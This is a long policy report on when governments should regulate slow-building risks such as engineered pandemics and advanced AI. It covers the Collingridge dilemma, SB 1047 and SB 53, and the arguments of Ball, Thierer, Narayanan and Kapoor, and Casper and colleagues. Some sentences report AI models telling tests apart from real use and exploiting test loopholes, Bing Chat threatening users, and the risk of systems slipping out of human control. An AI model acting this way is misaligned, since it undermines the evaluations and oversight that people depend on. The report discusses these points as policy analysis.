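# When governments should act on slow-developing technology risks, and what to prepare before then

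## Why the timing of government action is hard

Governments usually regulate a dangerous technology after it has hurt people. Factory safety rules, drug licensing and air traffic control largely developed this way. The method works tolerably well for most hazards, because the harm happens a little at a time and officials learn from each incident. It works badly for dangers that build up over years and may then do most of their damage at once. Engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be dangers of this kind. Governments that legislate early on either may target the wrong thing, but if they wait, they may miss the period when action would be useful. Much of the older literature on when to act starts from a book published in 1980.

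### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* starts from the idea that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have those effects and are able to change it. Collingridge claimed that one or both of these conditions are often missing (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

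The resulting dilemma is first a problem of information and later a problem of power. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its consequences to justify changing it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this line from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, their 2018 review of his work. Collingridge attributed the difficulty of late control to interdependence, because once other technologies have grown up around a given one, changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds a political cause, which is that people and firms with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it.

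Collingridge's own example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could still have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble. Hansard (1908), the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows members asking a minister in July of that year whether he would refuse to register any car capable of more than twenty miles an hour, or ban from the public highway any that could exceed fifteen. But one of them, Harold Cox, was complaining about dust and broken road surfaces. Nobody could have raised the harm from leaded petrol, which oil companies did not begin selling until the 1920s. Today the damage that cars do is well known, but they are hard to change because whole cities depend on them.

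Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict a technology's effects in its early years, so he favored decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to reverse. Genus and Stirling stress that he also made other suggestions, including keeping several technical options open (economists call the worth of doing so option value). Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that how much of it to buy depends on how likely and how bad the mistakes will be. Estimating that requires the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring air pollution.

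The objection seems right, and Croy's solution is sensible because ignorance comes in degrees. Someone judging the electric car in 1990 could foresee its effects far better than someone judging the petrol car in 1908. With many technologies, people can foresee some of the effects but not all of them.

The historical record also suggests that the dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds considerable success, even with civil nuclear power, which Collingridge had seen as the clearest case of his dilemma. Little was known about rare reactor accidents, but control was strong because the danger was confined to a small number of plants with competent operators and several layers of protection. The article finds that governments also do better when the technology is new but the way it causes harm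 is familiar, and when the risk comes from scientific research itself. They do worse with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people and politics respond, and capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define.

### A different difficulty: the pacing problem

Writers often conflate the Collingridge dilemma with the pacing problem, technology's tendency to change faster than law. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), an essay on Technology Liberation Front, a blog hostile to early regulation, calls the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem", but with more emphasis on social causes and a built-in preference for controlling technologies early in their development.

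Slow lawmaking and not knowing what to legislate are separate problems. A parliament that could pass any statute in an afternoon would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known what to write about cars. Legislators can also understand a harm perfectly well and have the technology change while they negotiate. Quicker procedures would help only with the pacing problem. The two problems make each other worse, since every year a bill spends in committee is another year in which the technology becomes harder to change.

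AI is a clear example of the pacing problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Some rules attach extra duties to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power each time someone uses it, so a threshold based on training may measure the wrong thing.

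### Slow build-up, sudden onset

Regulators typically let a harmful activity grow and then catch up with it, as they did with car exhaust. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as success only where nature can absorb the harm without collapsing suddenly or irreversibly. The risks covered in this report may not meet that condition.

A slow-developing risk builds up over years as the relevant knowledge spreads, tools get cheaper, and more people or more capable machines become able to cause harm. Once the harm begins, a government might have only weeks or less to respond. Even the build-up can be fast by a legislature's standards, as it plainly is in AI.

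In crisis research, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) proposed the term "creeping crisis" for a threat whose potential for disruption society does not fully understand. The European Union's strategy for the Baltic Sea region (EUSBSR) describes it as a threat that evolves over time, gives warning through smaller events, attracts varying attention and gets an inadequate response from the authorities. The Swedish Defence University's *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* (2021) lists pandemics and cyber threats among its examples. The concept adds to Collingridge's argument by separating the danger from the attention paid to it. The two can grow at different rates, so a threat can get worse for years without anybody experiencing it as a crisis.

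### Engineered pandemics and long-term AI governance

An engineered pandemic is an outbreak across many countries caused by a pathogen that people have altered or built, whether it escapes from a laboratory or someone releases it on purpose. The pathogen is contagious, unlike agents such as anthrax, which do not normally pass from person to person. In the 2010s many people reasonably thought it was too early for detailed laws. No engineered pandemic had happened, so estimates of the risk rested on argument and analogy. Experiments that might show how a virus becomes more transmissible could also help with surveillance and vaccines. After two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, virologists disagreed in public about whether the benefits were worth the danger. A legal definition broad enough to cover such work risked covering a lot of ordinary virology too. The United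 States mostly used softer measures, such as voluntary guidance in 2010 for companies that sell custom DNA.

Long-term AI governance covers the rules, institutions and international agreements meant for AI systems more capable than today's, and for effects that may take decades to play out. It covers deliberate misuse and what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, where systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. It overlaps with the regulation of present harms, such as biased hiring software, but is a separate subject. For most of the 2010s, the case for waiting was stronger for AI than for biology. The leading systems were narrow, such as those that played Go or labelled photographs, so a detailed law on more general systems would have had to regulate something that did not yet exist. Nobody could say with confidence which design would lead to general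 ability, which firms would build it, or what test would reveal that a system had become dangerous.

By the criteria in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, biology looks like an easier case than general-purpose AI. Infection is a familiar mechanism, and much of the risk begins in research, which governments already fund heavily. General-purpose AI is a diffuse capability that is hard to define. The comparison is only suggestive, because the article is mainly about environmental risk. The two areas also now overlap. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

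### What it means to be ready

As a working definition, an area is ready for a government measure when officials understand the problem well enough to target it, a measure exists that would help, somebody can carry it out, and it is politically feasible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* uses a similar scheme, which separates knowledge from control and divides control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Separating these conditions matters because "we are not ready" can mean that any of them is missing. An area that lacks understanding needs research, while one that lacks only political support may need a policy window, a short period when the will to act coincides with an available solution.

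Car exhaust in the United States met some of the conditions for government action but not others. By 1970, chemists had traced Los Angeles smog to exhaust, Congress was eager to act, and a new Environmental Protection Agency was about to open. But no carmaker had a device ready for mass production that would clean exhaust as thoroughly as Congress wanted. Congress legislated anyway, and catalytic converters reached most new American cars with the 1975 models, after regulators had postponed some of the deadlines. Governments therefore don't always have to wait until every condition is met, because a law can sometimes lead industry to develop the technology it requires. The risk was tolerable partly because regulators could postpone a deadline that the industry was going to miss.

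Readiness also depends on the kind of action a government is considering. Binding rules, which tell firms or laboratories what they must and must not do, require the most from all four parts of readiness. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviour, as engineers in mature safety-critical industries often must. No developer could therefore comply with a statute that required such assurances today.

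Officials need to know much less to use information powers, which let a government require disclosure, collect incident reports or protect whistleblowers. They mainly have to know who holds the information. In AI that is fairly clear, because developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their internal tests went, and most of this never leaves the company. China, the European Union and the United States have all called for such measures and begun to introduce them, though Bengio and colleagues think they are too recent to judge.

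A government can also spend money once there is something worth buying, such as protective equipment or better laboratory security, even without an agreed legal definition of the dangerous activity. It can also withhold money, as the United States did from 2014 to 2017, when it paused federal funding for certain experiments on influenza and coronaviruses without passing a law against them. Funding research requires little more than a well-posed question. A government can start building a staff of people who understand the technology earliest of all, before anyone knows which law they will have to enforce. It probably should, because some public institutions already struggle to find the technical expertise to engage with AI research.

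This order is rough, and politics can change it. Companies may fight a disclosure law as hard as a safety standard, and a finance ministry may refuse to pay for staff who have nothing to enforce yet.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. This closely resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but it also includes the risk that a bad early rule can become as hard to remove as a bad technology.

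AI also differs from Collingridge's account, in which knowledge of a technology improves with time while the power to control it declines. With AI, knowledge is not guaranteed to improve. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Some evidence is also missing only because companies keep it private. Waiting will not by itself fix either problem, which weakens any argument that governments can learn more simply by delaying.

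The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pointed to a partial solution to the timing problem. Companies and governments were developing early warning systems and risk frameworks. Some trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still found little evidence on how well these measures work in practice.

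People who accept everything above still disagree about what a government should do, and they take three broad positions. Some would wait until the danger is clearer, because rules written before then are likely to miss their target and are hard to repeal. Others would act before the evidence is complete, because by the time it is complete the harm may be irreversible or the technology beyond control. A third group would prepare now by building the knowledge, staff and legal powers needed for a good decision later, while leaving the most restrictive choices open.

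## The case for waiting until the danger is clearer

Some people who favour waiting take the danger seriously. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, puts the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 per cent. He defines superintelligence as AI that is robustly better than people at all intellectual work. He also regards AI-assisted bioweapons research as a real threat. Yet he has opposed most proposed AI laws, largely because he thinks they come too early.

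### Ball's three conditions

In the summer of 2024, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill to put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Ball called the bill premature in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Most of the bill's supporters agreed that existing models did not pose the threats they had in mind, and it would not have applied to any model then available to the public. AI research had stalled several times before and might stall again. If real evidence of danger appeared, legislators could aim a law at the most likely risks. The evidence would probably also prompt action by the federal government, which Ball thought was better suited to the job than a state.

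The bill's supporters answered that by then it would be too late. Ball replied that they could only be right if three things were all true:

1. AI models leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, which for SB 1047 meant damage of around $500 million.
2. Nobody controls those models properly. This could happen in four ways: the most advanced model is open from the start, so that anyone can download and run it; a company keeps its model closed but guards it badly; open developers catch up and release something equally dangerous; or a malicious group builds its own.
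3. Governments stay indifferent while all this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap the most believable of these. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the value of the target than on the attacker's skill, so a modest gain in a model's ability could lead to great harm. He accepted that something similar might be true of biology, but he thought people overrated that risk, since making a biological weapon also takes equipment and many practical steps.

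He thought control was unlikely to fail by any of the four routes. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and hardly anyone who could afford that would knowingly release a catastrophic one. Companies with closed models can watch how customers use them and cut off abusers. Meta and Mistral, which release open models, answer to investors and employees, and Meta had tested its latest model for dangerous abilities. A hostile state might build a dangerous model itself, but the threat of a lawsuit from California's attorney general would be unlikely to deter it.

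Ball did not believe governments would be indifferent. In 2020, American governments took control of much of daily life within weeks and spent trillions of dollars. He argued that the federal government could, if necessary, use the Defense Production Act to seize the computers and intellectual property of every leading AI company. California's legislators had already advanced SB 1047 far through the legislature without any evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe.

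The argument's force comes from requiring all three conditions to hold. Suppose the chance of a leap is 50 per cent, of a failure of control 30 per cent and of government indifference 20 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 3 per cent. Ball can therefore make the case without showing that any one condition is far-fetched.

### Do all three have to hold?

The three conditions are probably not independent, because a leap makes the other two more likely. A company that does not expect a new ability will not have built safeguards against it, and a government has little to react to if the first clear evidence is the disaster itself. The overall risk is the chance of a leap, multiplied by the chance that control fails given a leap, multiplied by the chance that governments do nothing given both. If those chances are 50, 60 and 50 per cent, the total is 15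 per cent, five times the earlier figure. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on assuming independence.

The condition about control is also easier to meet than Ball suggests, because only one of the four routes has to occur. If the routes were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 34 per cent. Ball mostly considers whether Meta or Mistral would knowingly release a dangerous model, but a developer could also release one unknowingly because its tests missed the danger. He mentions this possibility and answers that Meta takes testing seriously.

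Harm could also come from dangerous abilities that grow gradually. Governments would then have more time, but Ball concedes that they have a poor record with large problems that build up slowly, such as the federal debt. His confidence in government applies to sudden threats, which leave it the least time. His argument needs a danger frightening enough to make officials act and slow enough to leave them months to work in. A serious but limited cyberattack might meet both conditions, but nobody can count on one happening.

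Governments that take a danger seriously can still fail, because they may act too late or lack the tools they need. In 2020 they moved fast, but only after the coronavirus was already spreading in their countries, and the United States was short of working tests for the first crucial weeks. Similarly, seizing a company's computers would stop an AI model that existed only on them, but not one that thousands of people had already downloaded.

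Even so, Ball could still be right, because he claimed only that governments were unlikely to run out of time. But even a small chance of being too late could justify a law if the harm were large enough and the law's burden small enough. Ball thinks early laws are much more burdensome than they look.

### What an early law might lock in

He explained why in a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said, meaning that early choices make it harder to change course later. Wiblin, summarising the interview, lists three ways early regulation could go wrong. A law could address the wrong problem, such as AI that escapes human control when the real issue is the concentration of power. It could use the wrong tools, such as limits based on the computing power used in training, when it would be better to regulate companies. And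 it could work through the wrong institutions, which AI companies might capture.

Open models are Ball's main example of the first. He went into AI policy partly to defend them, because he thought that spreading the technology widely might stop a few huge companies from dominating everyone else. Strict safety rules could eliminate that protection. But he also said that open models might turn out to be terrible, and that people don't yet know enough to tell. Another of his examples is continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills on the job. Developers might achieve it by giving models a much larger working memory, which would change little for regulators. Or they might find a way for a model to keep rewriting itself as it learns, so that a test done before release could soon be out of date.

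The complaint about tools is the easiest to check. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million. As Lindsey (2026) explains in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, computing gets cheaper, so fewer models would have met the cost test over time. Better training methods might also produce a dangerous model with less computing power than the bill specified. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, worry about the opposite error, in which ordinary models grow until a rule meant for a few giants covers much of the industry. Both errors are plausible, since a limit on computing power alone tends to cover more models over time, while a limit on cost tends to cover fewer. A legislature could let an agency update the numbers, but Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, doubts that agencies would keep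 up, because American rulemaking has become so slow and exposed to lawsuits that they often avoid it.

Dickinson also cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a technology law whose faults took a long time to correct. Congress passed it in 1986 to punish hackers who broke into government systems, and in 1996 extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. The law banned "exceeding authorized access", and once computers were common at work, prosecutors and employers could argue that this covered an employee who checked her personal email against company policy. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021. This is strong evidence that bad rules last, but weaker evidence against acting early, because much of the trouble came from the 1996 amendment, when Congress had far more experience of computers than in 1986.

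Dickinson and Frazier accept that legislators will probably pass AI laws anyway. They want such laws to expire unless the legislature renews them, and enforcement to wait until an agency has the skill to enforce them. They don't expect many legislators to be that patient.

Ball's other argument in 2025 was about democracy. He said government is "sort of meant to be reactive", in that it responds to the public's impulses. After five months in the White House, he added that it is very hard for the American government to be anything else. But he makes exceptions where people understand both the problem and the remedy. Mathematicians have very good reason to believe that a powerful enough quantum computer would break much of today's encryption, so the federal government has already set standards for replacements. Ball puts parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same group, although they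 are less neatly defined. He therefore objects mainly to ambitious rules for AI systems as a whole, and is happy for governments to build defences now.

Wiblin objected that AI is not going to settle down, so the clarity Ball is waiting for may never arrive. A government that passed rules slightly early could at least see how they worked and revise them. Ball answered that he might be 60 or 70 per cent confident in his own picture of the future, which was enough to invest his own money on but not enough to recommend policies that affect millions of people. This modesty doesn't obviously favour waiting, because a decision not to regulate also affects millions of people and, as Collingridge pointed out, technologies become entrenched just as laws do.

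### Why Ball opposed one California bill and backed the next

Ball opposed SB 1047 even after the final amendments, which he thought had improved it. He disliked its liability provisions and computing threshold, and he was less sure than its supporters about what the catastrophic risks were. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later Ball supported its successor, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

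Ball gives several reasons for the change. Within about a month of the final amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ball tried it and concluded that superhuman programming and mathematics were close. He had also reached a better understanding with the people behind SB 1047, and SB 53 required less. He would probably have accepted some of it earlier, since he told a Lawfare podcast soon after the veto that transparency about safety plans was a good idea in general. SB 53 kept the computing threshold, which he still expects to work less well over time.

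In 2024 Ball wanted to wait until the potential for catastrophe was "more clearly demonstrated". He changed his mind because of a jump in general ability, which led him to infer that serious risks might be closer than he had thought. Nobody had demonstrated a catastrophe in the meantime. In practice he seems to ask for less evidence when a law is lighter, which is more sensible than requiring the same proof for every measure. This also brings his position closer to that of people who would start with modest laws straight away.

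Ball points out that no catastrophe has happened that SB 1047 would have prevented. This was a fair point at the time of the interview, and it suggests that the year's delay did little harm. But it is weak evidence, because someone who thought the bill essential could also have expected no catastrophe in the first year.

### Permissionless innovation and the courts

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, starts from a more general principle he calls "permissionless innovation": people should be free to develop and sell new things without asking the government first. In the R Street Institute interview *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he describes as a "mother, may I" approach. He would consider some form of precaution when a harm is "highly probable,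 tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

Read literally, that test would rule out early action on almost any slow-developing risk. An engineered pandemic would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but nobody can show that one is highly probable this year, and once the threat was immediate, governments could prevent little of the harm. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* gives a looser version of Thierer's view, that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. Even this version would rule out early action on most dangers that are still developing.

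Ball's position is narrower than Thierer's. Ball wants better evidence about particular dangers from AI, and he changed his view of legislation when he thought he had some. Thierer's presumption applies to technology in general and rests on a belief in freedom as well as doubts about prediction. However, Thierer (2025), in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, urged Congress to act promptly on AI policy, at a time when states such as California were writing their own rules.

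Thierer also argues that AI is already subject to many laws. *Adam Thierer Testimony* lists civil rights law, product recalls and the law on defective products among them. Dickinson takes this furthest and would leave most problems to the courts. Judges already decide whether a manufacturer was negligent or a product had a design defect, and they can apply a standard such as reasonable care to a machine that no legislator had imagined. Lawsuits also bring out facts about what went wrong.

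This argument is persuasive for ordinary accidents but not for catastrophes, because a court acts mainly after the harm, when the person responsible may be dead or unable to pay. Ball conceded this weakness in his own side's case when he told Wiblin that terrorists who cause a pandemic are liable for it, but suggested that suing them would be futile. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) object to leaving AI safety to the market for a related reason. The gravest risks fall largely on people outside the company and its customers, so competition gives the company too little reason to prevent them.

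People who want early rules often cite social media, which they say governments left alone for too long. *Will AI Regulation Avoid Past Mistakes, Make Different Ones* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, replies that this assumes early regulation would have led to a better online world. ITIF is right that nobody knows whether it would have, but it could also have made things worse, so the example doesn't help either side much.

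### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from a different forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will probably change society over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies have to build useful products with it, and other organisations have to adopt those products and rearrange their work, which is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. Ball, by contrast, expects general superintelligence fairly soon, though he agrees that its physical effects will take time.

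Narayanan and Kapoor are especially critical of policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. Such policies are hard to enforce, and they concentrate power in a few companies, whose failures then matter much more. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm of any kind and recover from it. If criminals use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, for example, the best place to stop them is in email systems and browsers, because a request for a polite business message doesn't show how the sender will use it. The same reasoning favours better computer security and pandemic preparation. They also support incident reporting and whistleblower protections, which would reduce uncertainty about the risks.

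This avoids a weakness in Ball's 2024 argument, since it does not depend on governments reacting brilliantly once a crisis begins. But it is only partly a case for waiting, because Narayanan and Kapoor would hold off only on restricting AI models. Disease surveillance and secure software take years to build, so a government that takes resilience seriously has to start spending on them before the danger is clear.

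The case for resilience is weakest where harm would be too large or too fast for a society to absorb. A society can recover from a wave of fraud, and banks learn from it what to fix. An engineered virus might kill millions of people before anyone had a vaccine. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and factories would be no protection, because the attacker would not have to wait for them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that attackers also need materials and practical skill, and that defenders can use AI too. The case for resilience therefore depends partly on defence keeping up with attack, which seems more likely for email than for viruses.

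### The law on digital tape

With the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress regulated a technology just before it changed. Sony had introduced digital audio tape in 1987. Copies made on ordinary cassettes got worse with each generation, but a digital copy was as good as the original, and record companies feared that people would stop buying music. *I'm in Love With My Car*, an article on the Act by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, says this was long before the iPod or the file-sharing service Napster.

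Congress required digital music recorders to contain a system that allowed a first copy of an original recording but blocked copies of that copy. It also charged manufacturers and importers 2 per cent of the price of each device, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8, and shared the money among record companies, publishers and musicians. In return, consumers could record for their own use without fear of being sued.

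Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) describes how this failed. The Act applied only to devices whose main purpose was recording music, so it didn't cover computers, which had many purposes. People used computers instead, with blank data discs that were physically the same as the special music discs and far cheaper. When the record industry tried to bring MP3 players under the Act, a federal appeals court refused. The fund held over $5 million in 2000 and had paid out everything by 2015.

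The history suggests that more time would not have prevented this mistake, though it looks like the kind Ball has in mind. Hull (2002), in *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*, describes the Act as a compromise that ended nearly twenty years of dispute among the interested parties. Authors Alliance adds that the decisive technical fact was well known in 1992: any device that handles data can copy digital music. Nobody in Congress could have predicted Napster, but an engineer could have told them that a rule for music recorders would not hold up. Authors Alliance concludes that "Congress didn't do its homework." If that is right, Congress needed better advice, which it could have had at the time.

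The mistake also did fairly little harm. The Act failed because the technology developed outside its scope, and computers and MP3 players flourished. Its ban on circumventing copy protection did last, reappearing in a broader form in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. On the whole, the Act is better evidence that early rules miss their target than that they stop a technology from developing.

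### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a more serious example, because regulation may have led to deaths. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for holding back civilian nuclear power, and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. The argument is that safety rules made reactors so expensive that power companies burned coal instead, and the smoke killed people. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. If so, many of the reactors that were never built would have saved lives too.

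Regulators easily overlook deaths of this kind. Dickinson describes the same problem at the Food and Drug Administration, where officials take the blame if they approve a harmful drug but rarely hear from people who died waiting for a good one. A government that acts early on AI or biology could make the same mistake, for instance by obstructing research that would have led to a vaccine.

But regulation was only one reason for the decline of nuclear construction in the United States. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as the supervision of labour. Safety rules may account for some of that increase too. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis,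 and power companies were cancelling reactors well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The timing of nuclear regulation also fits poorly with the case for waiting. American law required a licence for private reactors from 1954, before any commercial plant existed, and the industry then grew quickly for about two decades. Regulators tightened the rules during the 1970s, and again after Three Mile Island, when they ordered expensive changes to plants already running or half built. So what most resembles overregulation came late, and some of it was a response to a frightening accident. Ball says that the government "tends to lash out aggressively" when it feels threatened. He meant this as reassurance that it would act on AI in time, but rules written in reaction to a threat can be as clumsy as rules written too early, and they may last just as long.

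## The case for acting before the evidence is complete

Officials often write clumsy rules after a scare, and people who favour early action see this as a reason to write the rules before one. They argue that the harm could be irreversible, and that proof of the danger may come only when the harm occurs. They add that laws take years to pass and apply, while the industry grows and gains political power. If all this is true, a government that insists on proof will usually act too late.

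The most important claims are that the harm is irreversible and that proof comes late. If people could undo the harm, or if clear evidence came well before it, slow lawmaking and strong lobbies would make regulation frustrating but not hopeless.

### How well the steps hold

The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason for early rules on pathogens and on AI models that thieves might copy, but a weak one for regulating AI in general. Nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading, or an AI model once strangers have copied it. A model can also leak before its developer decides to release it, and Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives Meta's LLaMA as an example. Many other harms can be reversed. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft patched it and nobody came to harm.

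It is harder to judge whether proof will come only with the harm. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986 helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. But in that case there was evidence before the disaster. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and argued against the launch the night before, but managers overruled them.

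Scientists can also predict a harm before anyone can measure it. In 1974 two chemists worked out that the gases in spray cans could destroy ozone. The United States banned those gases from most sprays in 1978, seven years before British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. AI has no theory as reliable as that chemistry. Developers mostly learn what a model can do by testing it, and the Centre for Future Generations notes that people can add abilities after release by giving the model new tools or more training. Removing a model's safeguards can cost as little as $200. Tests before release can therefore miss dangers that appear only when people use the model.

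Lawmaking is slow compared with AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This mismatch is a good reason to start early, but also to keep early laws simple, since they will be old by the time they matter. Amodei describes the same problem in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. If the company sets a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that matter little can end up taking 95 per cent of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks can be missing from the list. Such a list would be harder to correct in legislation, because laws are much harder to rewrite than company policies.

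Industries also get better at defending themselves. Casper and colleagues describe a "deny and delay" strategy that companies used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The companies promoted biased science and told the public there was not yet enough evidence to act. AI companies are well placed to do the same, because they produce much of the research on AI and have funded or employed most academic computer scientists at some point. But public concern can grow along with an industry. In 2015, AI companies had far less political influence, but hardly any voters were asking legislators to regulate them. In June 2026, Amodei described a "remarkable public backlash" that had made policymakers unusually willing to act.

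### Strong and weak precaution

People who accept these steps often appeal to the precautionary principle, which is a family of rules. The strong version prohibits an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. In most countries, for example, a company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator accepts the evidence from its trials. The weaker versions only rule out using uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. A well-known example is the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It covers threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and calls for "cost-effective measures", so officials have to compare what a precaution costs with what it might prevent.

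The standard objection is that delay and prohibition carry risks too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, because regulation can also cause harm that nobody has ruled out. Amodei (2026) gives a personal reason for taking the harm from delay seriously in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His father died of a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later. If a precaution slowed such research, more people would die before a cure was found.

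This is a good objection to the strong version as a general rule. It applies much less to the weaker versions, under which officials should already consider the harm caused by delay. The strong version may also still be right in some cases. Drug licensing sometimes leads to deaths, as Dickinson pointed out, but few people want to abolish it.

In 2014, Nassim Taleb and colleagues proposed reserving the strong version of the precautionary principle for risks that could spread without limit and ruin everything, and handling local risks in the ordinary way. They thought that genetically modified crops called for the strong version and that nuclear power did not. Many biologists would say they were wrong about the crops. So even this narrow rule depends on judging which technologies could be ruinous, which is hard to do early.

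Estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are certainly rough, but a lack of data is no reason to treat the probability as zero, and a government that does nothing is betting that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer resilience to restriction, reject such estimates as "not meaningful" because no past data exist to calibrate them, according to a passage from their book *AI Snake Oil* quoted by Casper and colleagues.

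### The quarrel over "evidence-based" policy

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Casper and colleagues admit that it is awkward to be against evidence, but they object to requiring so much of it that governments cannot pass the rules that would produce it.

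They mainly argue that the existing evidence is a skewed sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong with Bing Chat. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A developer can fairly easily train a model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler biases remain in the words the model associates with that group. Many tests that are supposed to measure a model's safety mostly measure its general ability. A kind of disaster that has never happened leaves no record to study. A government that relies only on existing evidence will therefore neglect the dangers that companies keep quiet about or researchers struggle to study.

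Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while process rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. A lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because they help people find out what the risks are.

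The paper lists fifteen measures, most of which would require developers to keep records and share them. Developers would register their most advanced AI models with the government, report serious incidents, and have both their own staff and outsiders assess the risks. They would also document their security and any shutdown procedures. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and the law would protect whistleblowers. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the fifteen measures fully in place. Britain and the United States each had one, a government institute.

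The best argument for making documentation compulsory is that lawyers warn companies not to record dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design fault can lose a lawsuit years later. Without a legal duty to keep records, a careful company has a reason to know less about its own products, or at least to write less down, so governments will not get this evidence by waiting.

Casper and colleagues' historical examples are less convincing, because they pick cases in which the alarm was justified. In 1977 American regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it had given rats bladder cancer. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label, which stayed until 2000, after scientists had concluded that saccharin caused the cancer through a mechanism that does not occur in people. Tobacco companies used demands for more evidence as a pretext, but such demands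 can also be justified.

The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. In one of the criticized papers, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues reasonably object that five of the seventeen did not disclose their ties to companies, but they also accept that ignorance can justify delaying a substantive rule.

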